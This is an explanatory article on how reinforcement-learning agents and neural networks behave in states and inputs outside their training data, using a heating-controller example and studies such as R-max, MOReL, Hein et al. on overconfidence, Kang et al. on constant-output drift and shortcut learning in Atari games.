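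*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can reach states it didn't know existed. When it reaches one, it gives each action the mean of that action's values over all known states, then continues learning. The paper's example is a spacecraft that has explored its home planet and then leaves it.

In the heating table, the seven values for each action add up to −19.02, so each action averages about −2.72. This is a more realistic estimate than zero, but it gives no reason to prefer one action, so the tie-break heats the room again. The actions tie because the trained range is symmetric. If the simulator had covered only −1 to 3, the averages would be −3.02 for "heat", −2.10 for "off" and −1.18 for "cool". The controller would then cool in every unseen state, even when the room is four degrees too cold.

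Zhu and colleagues use the average only as a starting point for learning. Their main result shows how quickly the agent recovers by bounding its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an optimal policy. After many episodes, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes double the bound on total loss and halve the bound on average loss per episode. They describe this growth as comparable with that of the best methods that know every state from the start. However, the full bound matches those methods only if the number of steps in an episode is no greater than the number of actions divided by the number of states. For the heating controller that ratio is 3/7, so even a one-step episode is too long.

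The proof also needs two strong assumptions. The first, the "homeland" condition, is that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known one. This is true at e = 4, but false if the target temperature is the state missing from training. The second is that any action in any state can lead to every other state in one step. With 10,000 episodes of ten steps and a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, each of these transitions must have a probability of at least 0.4 per cent, but a heater can't take a room from −3 to 3 in one step. The paper's main text includes proofs for the method but no experiments.

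Zhu and colleagues describe theirs as the first model of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning, but related work is older. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes an agent that discovers unforeseen variables through an expert's advice. The agent learned optimal policies in problems with around a million states.

### From tables to shared parameters

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* by Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) describes a simulated robot that waters plants in a room but receives rewards only in the left half. The robot can visit the right half, so only the rewards there are unseen. With a table, the problem is formally unsolvable because there is no data on whether plants on the right need water. A neural network trained to predict rewards generalized from the left half to the right, and the robot watered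 plants on both sides. The network's prediction error was nearly the same in both halves (a ratio of 1.004).

They then added cacti to the right half only. Watering a cactus loses a point, but the robot never observes this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different in its input, and the error ratio rose to more than two billion. A table would have had no learned reward for either object, so this failure came from the same sharing that solved the first problem.

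As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and optimised the policy for the most pessimistic of a random sample of them. In a test with five new types of plant, the ordinary policy watered one type about four times per episode, as often as familiar plants. The cautious policies watered that type about 80 per cent less and the familiar plants slightly more. However, the ordinary policy's average for that type was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval across repeated runs of 0.8 to 8 waterings per episode.

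### An exact record of visits

If each state has its own row and the program stores a visit count beside each entry, it can check exactly whether training ever tried an action in a state. Function approximation doesn't allow this exact check. The count can't detect changed dynamics, such as ice on a familiar road, but it lets the program respond to an unvisited row instead of using its initial zeros.

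One response to an unseen state is to decline to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a type of learner that must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". When it outputs "I don't know", it then observes the answer, possibly with noise. With high probability, all its predictions in a run must be accurate. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also stay below a fixed limit, even if an opponent chooses the inputs.

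The simplest algorithm in "Knows What It Knows" is in effect a table. It memorises each answer, so without noise it outputs "I don't know" at most once per input. Noise increases that number. A learner may have to output "I don't know" 738 times to estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

An assumption about the environment can greatly reduce the number of "I don't know" outputs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has one customer who starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With 20 customers, a learner that memorises the outcome for every possible group could output "I don't know" more than a million times. A learner that knows the rule but not who the two people are needs at most 380 such outputs to identify them. If the heating controller assumes that each action changes the temperature by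 a fixed amount, it can abstain three times, once per action, and then predict the next temperature at any e. But its predictions are guaranteed to be accurate only if the assumption is true. With the heat pump that reverses above 3, this learner would predict wrongly at e = 4 without abstaining.

Some problems remain hard to learn even when the learner's assumption is correct. Suppose an outcome requires every condition in an unknown subset of n yes-or-no conditions to hold. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 conditions, that is about a million abstentions, compared with at most 41 mistakes.

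### Optimism for exploring, pessimism for deployment

An agent that is still learning can treat an empty row as a reason to explore. In *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent starts by marking every entry "unknown" and assumes that an unknown action earns the highest possible reward forever. It plans on that assumption, so it seeks out unknown actions whenever they look better than the known ones. Once it has tried an action often enough, it marks the entry "known", replaces the assumption with what it observed and plans again. The resulting policy either already performs well or leads quickly to new information.

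Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, R-max comes close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, though that number can still be very large. For the seven-state office, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 3, a permitted error of 0.1 and a policy that settles within ten steps, the proof's formula gives about 600 billion trials per entry. This is a worst-case figure for noisy environments, and one trial per entry is enough in the noise-free simulator.

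R-max overestimates the value of untried actions by design. A zero entry had the same effect by accident when the policy trained on the old thermostat's logs heated at e = 3. During training, an overestimate corrects itself because the agent tries the action and each poor reward lowers the estimate. An underestimate would persist, because the agent would avoid the action and never discover that it was good.

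Once the table is frozen and deployed, optimism becomes the riskier choice, because an optimistic error repeats every time the state comes up, while a pessimistic one only means a missed opportunity. The R-max guarantee also doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the one action that avoids a very bad state, so they measure success by the reward achievable from the worst starting state. A vehicle that crashed while exploring would meet that standard if it then earned the most reward still achievable after the crash.

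*MOReL* (2020) is a pessimistic counterpart to R-max for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It trains a model of the environment and sends any unknown state-action pair to a final state called HALT, with a large negative reward, so the policy learns to stay where the data are. The method has no exact record of visits, so, as Jeen explains, it trains several models and marks a pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends simulated runs that enter unfamiliar regions, but gives zero reward from then on. This discourages the agent only if staying in familiar regions is worth more than zero. In the office, zero is a perfect score, so this rule would encourage the agent to leave those regions.

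Pessimism about untried actions keeps a policy inside its known range but doesn't help it choose an action outside that range. If the programmer gives every untried entry a value of −30, the value of losing three points a step forever, the policy from the thermostat's logs correctly cools at e = 3. When the sun pushes the room to e = 4, all three entries are −30, and the tie-break rule selects heating. Fonteneau and colleagues suggest computing both a cautious and an optimistic plan; if the two agree, further exploration may be unnecessary.

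### When nearly every state is new

An exact test for novelty is useful only if most states in normal operation also appeared in training. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's watering robot works in a ten-by-ten grid with eight plants, each with three levels of dryness. Even this small environment has more than 10²¹ states. They trained the robot for ten million steps, so it can have visited at most one state in a hundred trillion. A visit count would flag almost every state in normal operation, so it could not distinguish normal operation from a real change, such as someone replacing the plants with cacti.

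Rounding the readings or grouping the states makes the counts useful again, but each count then covers a whole cell instead of a single state. A count of zero means that training never reached any state in the cell, but a high count doesn't prove that it reached the state the system is in now. If the watering robot's cells recorded only the positions of objects, a cactus in a plant's usual place would be treated as familiar.

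## What does a deep network output far from its training data?

A deep network produces an output for any input of the right size, however unfamiliar. Far from the training data, that output may continue a trend in a straight line, become more and more confident, or settle near a fixed average answer. The behavior depends on the network's design and on how the input differs from the training data.

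### Why a network always produces an output

A neural network is a chain of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases by gradient descent, which reduces the error on the training data in many small steps.

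A very small network can reproduce the heating table from e = 1 to e = 3. It has two units,

u = max(0, e − 1) and v = max(0, e − 2),

and three outputs:

Q(e, heat) = −2.9 − 2.71u + 2.71v

Q(e, off) = −1 − 1.9u − 0.81v

Q(e, cool) = −u − 0.9v

At e = 3, u is 2 and v is 1, so the outputs are −5.61, −5.61 and −2.9, as in the table. At e = 2.5, where the plain table returned three zeros, "cool" has the highest value (−1.95) and the controller correctly cools. The formulas produce outputs for any number, so no state is missing.

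All states share the same weights, so training in one state changes the outputs in others. If a training step raises the weight on u in the "heat" formula by 0.1, the value of heating rises by 0.1 at e = 2 and by 0.2 at e = 3. It also rises by 3.9 at e = 40, a state that never appeared in training.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The output of a ReLU network consists of straight or flat pieces joined at kinks. The small heating network has its last kink at e = 2, so each of its outputs follows a straight line from there on. Any ReLU network has a finite number of pieces, so it must eventually become straight in every direction, but that could happen very far from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it happens almost immediately outside the training range. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions there, and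 the lines always explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. The pattern held across different depths, widths and training settings.

They also proved a version of this for networks with two layers. Take a direction v from the origin, move out to the point tv, and then move a further distance h. As t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β · h,

where f is the network's output and β is a slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The error in the slope shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps, so for real networks the evidence comes from the experiments.

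Straight-line extrapolation fits most curved functions poorly. Xu and colleagues' networks failed outside the training range on quadratics, cosines and square roots, but they did well on linear functions when the training data covered every direction from the origin. They did much worse on linear functions when the data held one input constant or restricted some inputs to negative values. Spurious correlations create similar gaps in training data, such as when the images show camels only in deserts and never on grass.

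In the office, the temperature after choosing "off" is e, a linear function, and training on values of e from −3 to 3 covers both directions. A network that learned to predict this temperature could therefore be right even at e = 40. Q-values are harder to extrapolate because they curve. The correct values for cooling from e = 1 to e = 5 are 0, −1, −2.9, −5.61 and −9.05, so each drop is larger than the last.

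Changing the fixed function that each unit applies changes how the network extrapolates. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well but not the other functions they tried. With units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic, but four-layer networks didn't, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

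### The heating controller at five degrees

The small network's formulas give the following values beyond e = 3. These values continue the straight line through the learned values at e = 2 and e = 3.

| State e | heat | off | cool | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.61 | −2.90 | −1.00 | cool |
| 3 | −5.61 | −5.61 | −2.90 | cool |
| 4 | −5.61 | −8.32 | −4.80 | cool |
| 5 | −5.61 | −11.03 | −6.70 | heat |
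| 6 | −5.61 | −13.74 | −8.60 | heat |

At e = 4 the controller correctly cools the room and brings it back into its trained range. At e = 5 it heats the room, which then gets hotter without end. The lines for heating and cooling cross at about e = 4.43, although nothing about the office changes there. A network that also learned the cold half of the table and extended it in the same way would cool the room at e = −5.

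The network's outputs don't show that its choice at e = 5 is wrong. It rates "heat" 1.09 higher than "cool", slightly more than the best action's lead of 1 at e = 0 and e = 1, where the table is right. The correct values at e = 5 are −17.83 for heating and −9.05 for cooling. The network overestimates both, but heating by much more.

The mistake comes from the simulator, which clips the temperature at 3. Heating at e = 2 takes the simulated room to 3, and heating at e = 3 leaves it there, so both earn the same rewards and have the same value. The network extends this flat line beyond e = 3, so an error that was harmless inside the trained range determines the choice at e = 5. Heating at e = 3 is really worth −9.05. With that value, the line for heating would fall by 3.44 per degree and the line for cooling by 1.9, and the two would never cross.

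Widening the simulator to ±20 degrees only moves the error farther out. Heating then has the same value at 19 and 20, and the extended lines make the controller heat at e = 22. The wider range is good enough for an office, which won't get that hot, but may not be for a machine whose simulator cannot cover all the conditions that can occur.

### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes by computing a score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the leading class gets a probability of 73 per cent if the scores differ by 1, 99.3 per cent if they differ by 5, and 99.995 per cent if they differ by 10. If the scores follow straight lines with different slopes, the difference keeps growing as inputs get farther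 from the training data, and the leading class's probability approaches 100 per cent.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network will classify almost any input with high confidence if the input is multiplied by a large enough number. This holds as long as no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the outer region, which they consider very likely in a normally trained network. The theorem applies even if the confident answer is wrong or the input doesn't belong to any of the classes.

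To find how much scaling this takes, they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a classifier assigned 99.9 per cent confidence to one class. They also measured average confidence on ordinary images. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

| Training images | Confidence on similar test images | On images from another dataset | On noise images | Median scaling factor for 99.9% |
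|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 65.4% (clothing) | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 80.0% (SVHN) | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 57.0% (SVHN) | 61.4% | 9.9 |

The classifiers were less confident on these unscaled, unfamiliar images than on familiar ones in every case, but still far too confident for pictures that contain none of the classes. Scaling the images pushed confidence towards certainty. Searching for the variation of each noise image that raised confidence most also brought the average to about 100 per cent for all four classifiers, without any scaling. The theorem doesn't apply directly to valid images, because their pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. However, when Hein and colleagues forced the scaled images back into that range, ordinary classifiers still gave at least 98.7 per cent of them a confidence above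 95 per cent.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only increases the distance at which the problem appears. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give equal probabilities on noise images and on the worst variations of them that a search could find. This raised the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, but made no difference for CIFAR-100. Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because each unit's output fades to zero as the input moves away from a stored example, so far-away inputs get nearly equal probabilities for every class.

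### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that confidence usually falls on images and text as they become less familiar. The outputs drift towards what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored. In symbols, it is the value of c that minimises

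(1/N) · Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data and L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. They tested three losses, each of which produces a different constant:

- For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the constant gives each class its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, that is 10 per cent each.
- For mean squared error, it is the average of the training answers.
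- For Gaussian negative log-likelihood, where the network predicts both a value and its uncertainty, the constant is the average answer with a wide uncertainty.

The Gaussian networks predicted greater uncertainty as inputs became stranger, as expected if their outputs were moving towards the constant. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that outputs shrink towards zero.

Kang and colleagues used eight training datasets, covering small and large collections of photographs, product pictures, groups of living and non-living things, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. They tested the networks on noisy or blurred images, sketches, clip art, new kinds of animals and objects, patients from other countries and reviews by other customers. As the test data became less like the training data, average outputs moved closer to the constant, fairly consistently across losses, network designs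 and kinds of change. The review result is weaker evidence because they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could exaggerate the movement toward the constant.

Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity with a second, simpler model trained to distinguish the training data from the test data. The score is the average probability this model assigns to test examples coming from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the model can't distinguish the two sets, and a score of 1 means it always can. They acknowledge that the score can mislead. If the training set contained cars of many colours and the test set contained only the red ones, the second model could easily separate the two sets, even though the network would handle red cars well. Their measure of distance from the constant is also comparable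 only between datasets with a similar mix of labels. Both figures are averages over a dataset, so they don't show what the network will do with a particular image.

The drift seems to occur because the layers give little weight to features that weren't useful in training. Suppose a late unit computes 3a + 0b + 0.5, where a is a feature that was useful in training, b is one that wasn't, and 0.5 is the bias. A familiar input with a = 2 and b = 0 gives 6.5. An unfamiliar input with a = 0 and b = 2 is just as strong, but b has a weight of zero, so the result is only the bias, 0.5.

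Kang and colleagues observed this pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, less of each image's internal signal lined up with the network's largest weights. The signal shrank layer by layer, and the biases came to dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. The signal also shrank in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

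A network's outputs don't always drift toward a constant far from its training data. Kang and colleagues changed digit images with an adversarial method, which adjusts pixels to increase the network's error. A second model could easily tell these images from the training set, but the network's outputs moved further from the constant and its internal signals grew. The researchers suggest that the adjustments aligned the signals with the weights.

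The other exception came from image noise, not an adversary. Kang and colleagues tested a network that estimated ages from faces. When they blurred the images, its predictions drifted towards its average answer. When they added impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over an image, it predicted older and older ages. They suspect that it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise added a false version of a feature the network used, whereas blur removes detail.

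### When the constant answer is to abstain

A developer can sometimes arrange for the constant answer to be a cautious one. Kang and colleagues gave a network ten equally common classes and the option to abstain. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. Any fixed label is right a tenth of the time, so without looking at the image its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

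A network trained to predict the reward of each choice therefore has an optimal constant solution of −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. As its outputs drift towards those values, it abstains more often. On a familiar image, it should choose a label only if the chance of being right is above 80 per cent, because only then is the expected reward above zero.

An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never learns to abstain, because abstaining is never the correct label. On unfamiliar images, its outputs drift towards 10 per cent for each class, but it still picks whichever class is slightly ahead. Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor outperformed the classifier by a growing margin as the images became less familiar. It still earned less than a policy that used the unfamiliar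 data to set its threshold for abstaining.

This works only with certain rewards and mixes of classes. If the penalty for a wrong label were less than a ninth of a point, any fixed label would have a positive average reward, and the best constant answer would be to guess. Guessing is also the best constant answer if 90 per cent of the training images belong to one class. Always choosing that class gives an average reward of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so a network that drifts towards the constant answer would choose it more often on unfamiliar images.

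For the heating controller, the constant depends on how often training visited each state. If it visited all seven equally, all the actions average −2.72 and tie, as they did under the default Zhu and colleagues proposed for unknown states. If half the training data came from e = 0 and the rest was spread evenly, "off" would average −1.59 and the other two about −2.00. A controller that drifted to these values would choose "off" in an unfamiliar state, like one with "off" as its hand-written default. A network whose only input is one temperature probably wouldn't drift this way, but one that read the temperature from a camera image might. Kang and colleagues studied single decisions and left Q-learning for later work.

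### Larger inputs and lost features

The three findings are compatible because an input can be unfamiliar in different ways, and the same network can respond differently to each. Multiplying an image's pixels by ten makes the features the network uses much stronger, so the scores spread apart. Rotating or blurring the image can remove those features, leaving the scores to depend mostly on the biases. Kang and colleagues' theory applies to ReLU networks with no biases before the last layer. In these networks, doubling an input exactly doubles what reaches that layer. Their theorem covers inputs of limited size, so it doesn't conflict with the growth that Hein and colleagues proved for unlimited scaling.

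The number of input values also matters. A single temperature reading can leave the trained range only by going higher or lower, and the network's units still respond. An image has thousands of pixels, and most ways of changing it affect combinations of pixels that the network never learned to use. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives a mathematical reason. In very wide networks with many input values, training on one example affects the outputs for others almost equally, as long as the inputs aren't too large. Many unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size therefore get nearly the same output.

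However, a network with many input values doesn't always give a constant output far from its training data. Hein and colleagues' scaled images had as many pixels as the originals, and impulse noise pushed the age estimates away from the average. A forum comment, *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, proposes a similar division between inputs that contain nothing the model can use and inputs whose features have extreme values, and lists unseen mixtures of familiar features as a separate case. The comment is labelled as speculation, but its division fits these experiments better than a single scale of distance from the training data does.

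Layer normalisation can stop a network's outputs from growing without limit far from the training data. It rescales the numbers within a layer by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Ziomek and colleagues proved that infinitely wide networks with at least one layer-normalisation layer, trained to convergence, have bounded average outputs even infinitely far from the data. For networks without one, they proved that some training sets lead to unlimited growth. In small experiments, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

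They also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. For sizes in the training range, the networks explained about 60 per cent of the variation with or without layer normalisation. For larger proteins, they explained 50 per cent with it and 31 per cent without it. Errors increased with protein size for all the networks, but most for those without layer normalisation.

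A bounded output can still be wrong. Ziomek and colleagues point out that levelling off is a mistake when the true trend continues. The bound also depends on how the network is trained, since they showed that some weights fit the training data perfectly and still give unlimited outputs, even with layer normalisation. In the office, levelling off before the heating and cooling lines crossed at e = 4.43 would help, but levelling off after that point would preserve the wrong choice.

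*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a constant output can be more dangerous than a diverging one because it looks plausible. In a burning building, a simple range check would catch a predicted temperature of 900 degrees but not one of 20 degrees. The argument is weaker when the constant leads to a safe action, as in the abstention experiment, where the output of 0 meant abstaining, which the developers wanted.

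### Attention and language models

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, combine information through attention, a weighted average of other items in the input. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses attention-based models that receive a table of labelled examples and a new case to classify. If the new case is so far from the examples that the model weights them all about equally, the average is the same whatever the case is. The model then gives every such case the same prediction, so it is no more accurate on them than a rule that always outputs one class. The proof applies only when the weights become nearly equal, which it assumes, and it doesn't guarantee that the shared prediction is the best constant prediction.

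Kang and colleagues' only test on text used a small transformer and Amazon reviews. Language models that write whole answers are harder to describe with a single constant. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) studied finetuning, the extra training that teaches a general model how to respond. Some finetuning examples involve facts the model never learned in its earlier training. When users later asked about unfamiliar subjects, the models' wrong answers tended to resemble the responses in those examples. The models learned to make up confident answers if those responses were confident, and became more likely to say "I don't know" if the responses said that. The default therefore depends on the responses in those examples, which developers can change.

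### Overestimated actions in Q-learning

Q-learning makes extrapolation errors worse because it uses the highest estimated action value. Suppose two actions are both worth −5, and each estimate is equally likely to be −4 or −6. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is −4 in three cases out of four, so its average is −4.5. With ten such actions, the average rises to about −4.0. The update rule uses that maximum as the value of the next state, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

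Exploration corrects such overestimates, but offline reinforcement learning trains only on recorded data, so the agent never tries the overestimated action. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) identifies straight-line extrapolation as a main cause of these errors. Suppose a heater has a dial from −1 for full cooling to 1 for full heating, and the logs contain only settings between −0.6 and 0.6. If the learned value is still rising at 0.6, a ReLU network will continue the rise and place the maximum at 1, as far from the data as the dial goes.

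The paper found this pattern in value networks trained only on recorded actions from simulated robots. In four datasets, the recorded actions averaged 62 to 84 per cent of the largest possible size, while the highest-valued actions found by search averaged 95 to 99 per cent. Layer normalisation barely changed these figures. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) had shown that layer normalisation prevents extreme overestimates, but a bounded value can still be the highest one available, so the policy can still choose an untried action.

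Large actions aren't necessarily bad, and the data can't show whether a rising trend continues. The 2025 paper therefore argues that values outside the data should stay below the best value inside it. Its method, PARS, combines layer normalisation with larger rewards, which make the network treat recorded and unrecorded actions as less alike. It also adds artificial training examples of impossible actions, hundreds of times beyond the machine's limits, and gives them the lowest possible value so that the trend slopes downwards. PARS matched or beat the best earlier methods on a range of standard tasks. But PARS adds these penalties only in recorded states, so it wouldn't show which action the heating controller should take at e = 5, where the values of all three actions are extrapolated.

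### Familiar objects in unseen combinations

Value estimates can also fail when nothing in the input is extreme. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents at a simulated roundabout with four other vehicles. These vehicles were either all cars or all bicycles in training, but a mixture in testing. Training included only two of the 16 possible arrangements of cars and bicycles.

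One of the agents used conservative Q-learning, an offline method designed to give low values to unfamiliar actions. In mixed traffic, its Q-values stayed close to those for familiar traffic, but the rewards it collected were often quite different. Duan and colleagues describe this as a sign of memorising. Cars and bicycles differ in size, speed and acceleration, so a good response to one can cause a crash with the other. As with the heating controller at e = 5, the values looked normal when the policy was wrong. In a team combat game, agents trained in teams of one unit type also performed worse in mixed teams, by 55.2 per cent in teams of five and 33.3 per cent in teams of three.

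Duan and colleagues argue that more exploration can't solve this, because no policy can reach mixed traffic in a simulator that never generates it. A developer could easily change the simulator to generate all 16 arrangements, but twenty vehicles of five types could be arranged in about 95 trillion ways.

Their alternative was a diffusion model, which generates a plan by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They trained it to imitate successful runs and told it which types of vehicle were present. It had almost half as many crashes in mixed traffic as the other methods, although it trained on a narrower range of situations than the agents that learned by exploring. Because it imitates instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value, it avoids one source of error. It still had difficulty with objects that were missing from its training data.

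## How do deep reinforcement learning agents behave when a familiar task changes?

A trained agent can lose most of its score after small changes to a familiar task, even when people find the new version easier. Some agents stop doing anything useful, while others remain skilful but pursue something their designers didn't intend.

### States that training could and couldn't reach

Witty and colleagues group states by whether an agent could reach them. On-policy states are the states an agent encounters when it follows its learned policy from its usual starting point. Off-policy states are ones it could reach from there by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid in the task, but no sequence of actions leads to them in the training environment. An image that no valid state could produce, such as a screen of random pixels, belongs to none of these groups.

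Suppose the heating controller's simulator always starts the room at e = 3. The trained policy cools the room to 2, 1 and then 0, so the states from 3 to 0 are on-policy. The states from −1 to −3 are off-policy, because the room would reach them if the controller kept cooling. The simulator never goes above 3, so e = 4 is unreachable.

To perform well in a state, an agent must accurately estimate the future reward its policy will collect, and that reward must be close to the best achievable. A fully explored Q-table can meet both conditions in all on-policy and off-policy states, but Witty and colleagues remark that most observers wouldn't say it generalises.

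Only a test in unreachable states reveals this. At e = 4, the heating table's estimate of future reward is 0. But if the room could get hotter without limit, the table's policy would collect a discounted total of −140, compared with −5.61 for the best policy.

Unreachable states are also useful to an outside evaluator who can't see the training logs, because the agent cannot have encountered them during training. It may have visited an off-policy state while exploring, so success there could come from memory.

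### Small changes to Amidar

Witty and colleagues ran this test on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of line segments and scores the first time it covers each one. Touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN) with the best improvements available in 2018. It estimated Q-values from screen images. Every game starts from the same position and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent can score well by repeating one good route.

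The researchers built a copy of the game that let them edit the board before play began. They made five kinds of change, each of which put the agent in an unreachable state:

- filling in one to four segments, as if the player had already covered them
- adding one new segment
- moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path
- removing one to four enemies
- starting the player in a random position away from the enemies

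In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth of its original value, even though it left slightly less of the level to complete. Filled segments and random starts hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still in these games, and many episodes ended before it had covered one segment.

The researchers trained separate agents on each kind of change to check that the changed games were still playable. These agents earned 94 per cent of the original agent's normal reward with an added segment, 90 per cent with random starts, 77 per cent with filled segments and 74 per cent with a moved enemy. The difficulty of the task therefore can't explain the original agent's collapse in the filled-segment and random-start games. The result for removed enemies is harder to interpret, because even the agent trained on that change earned only 14 per cent.

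In normal games, the errors in the network's value estimates were small and about equally split between too high and too low. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated future reward, and its overestimates were largest where the actual reward was lowest. It could therefore assign a high value to a state in which the agent was standing still and about to lose.

The researchers produced the off-policy states by letting a person or another trained agent play the first part of the game, or by making the agent take 10 or 20 random moves partway through. The agent coped better with these states than with unreachable ones, where episodes were shorter and the overestimates were larger.

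The most effective remedy was to start every training episode with 50 random moves. This nearly doubled the agent's reward, both from positions that human players had reached and in all five kinds of unreachable state. Random moves can't remove an enemy or fill in a distant segment, so the benefit extended well beyond the states they added to training. When an enemy had moved, this agent scored almost as well as one trained specifically for that change.

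Longer training, by contrast, kept raising the agent's normal score but slightly lowered its performance in changed games. Shrinking some of the network's layers helped a little, which would make sense if the larger network had more room to memorise the agent's usual route. All these results come from one game and one family of algorithms.

### Easier versions of Atari games

When an agent's score falls after a task changes, the new version may simply be harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by focusing on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. If people do at least as well as before, added difficulty can't explain why an agent does worse.

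The researchers' software, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting values in its memory as it runs. It can stop the traffic, recolour a ball or remove an enemy. The researchers tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. The paper gives the total as 30 variations in one sentence, but its full list has 32.

The six deep learning algorithms were DQN, three variants of it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), and two methods that adjust the policy directly (PPO and IMPALA). C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and never on the variations. During evaluation, the game replaced a quarter of their chosen actions with the previous one, so a memorised sequence of moves would soon have gone wrong.

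Pong provides the clearest result. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height predicts the ball's height well. In the changed version, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15, even though the ball and the agent's own paddle worked as before. An agent that followed the ball would hardly have been affected.

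This is shortcut learning, because the agent had learned to choose the right actions using a cue that accompanies the relevant one in training but isn't necessary for the task. Inspecting the network didn't reveal the shortcut. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a person looking at the maps would probably have concluded that the agent was following the ball.

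The scores below are for the original game and one variation. The agents' scores are averages that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of results.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: all dangers removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
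| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Star Gunner: mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed, she could reach the joey safely, but PPO agents scored nothing. The player also earns points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues observe that the agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. Without monkeys to punch, the agents couldn't earn the points they had learned to collect, and they didn't pursue the points that were still available.

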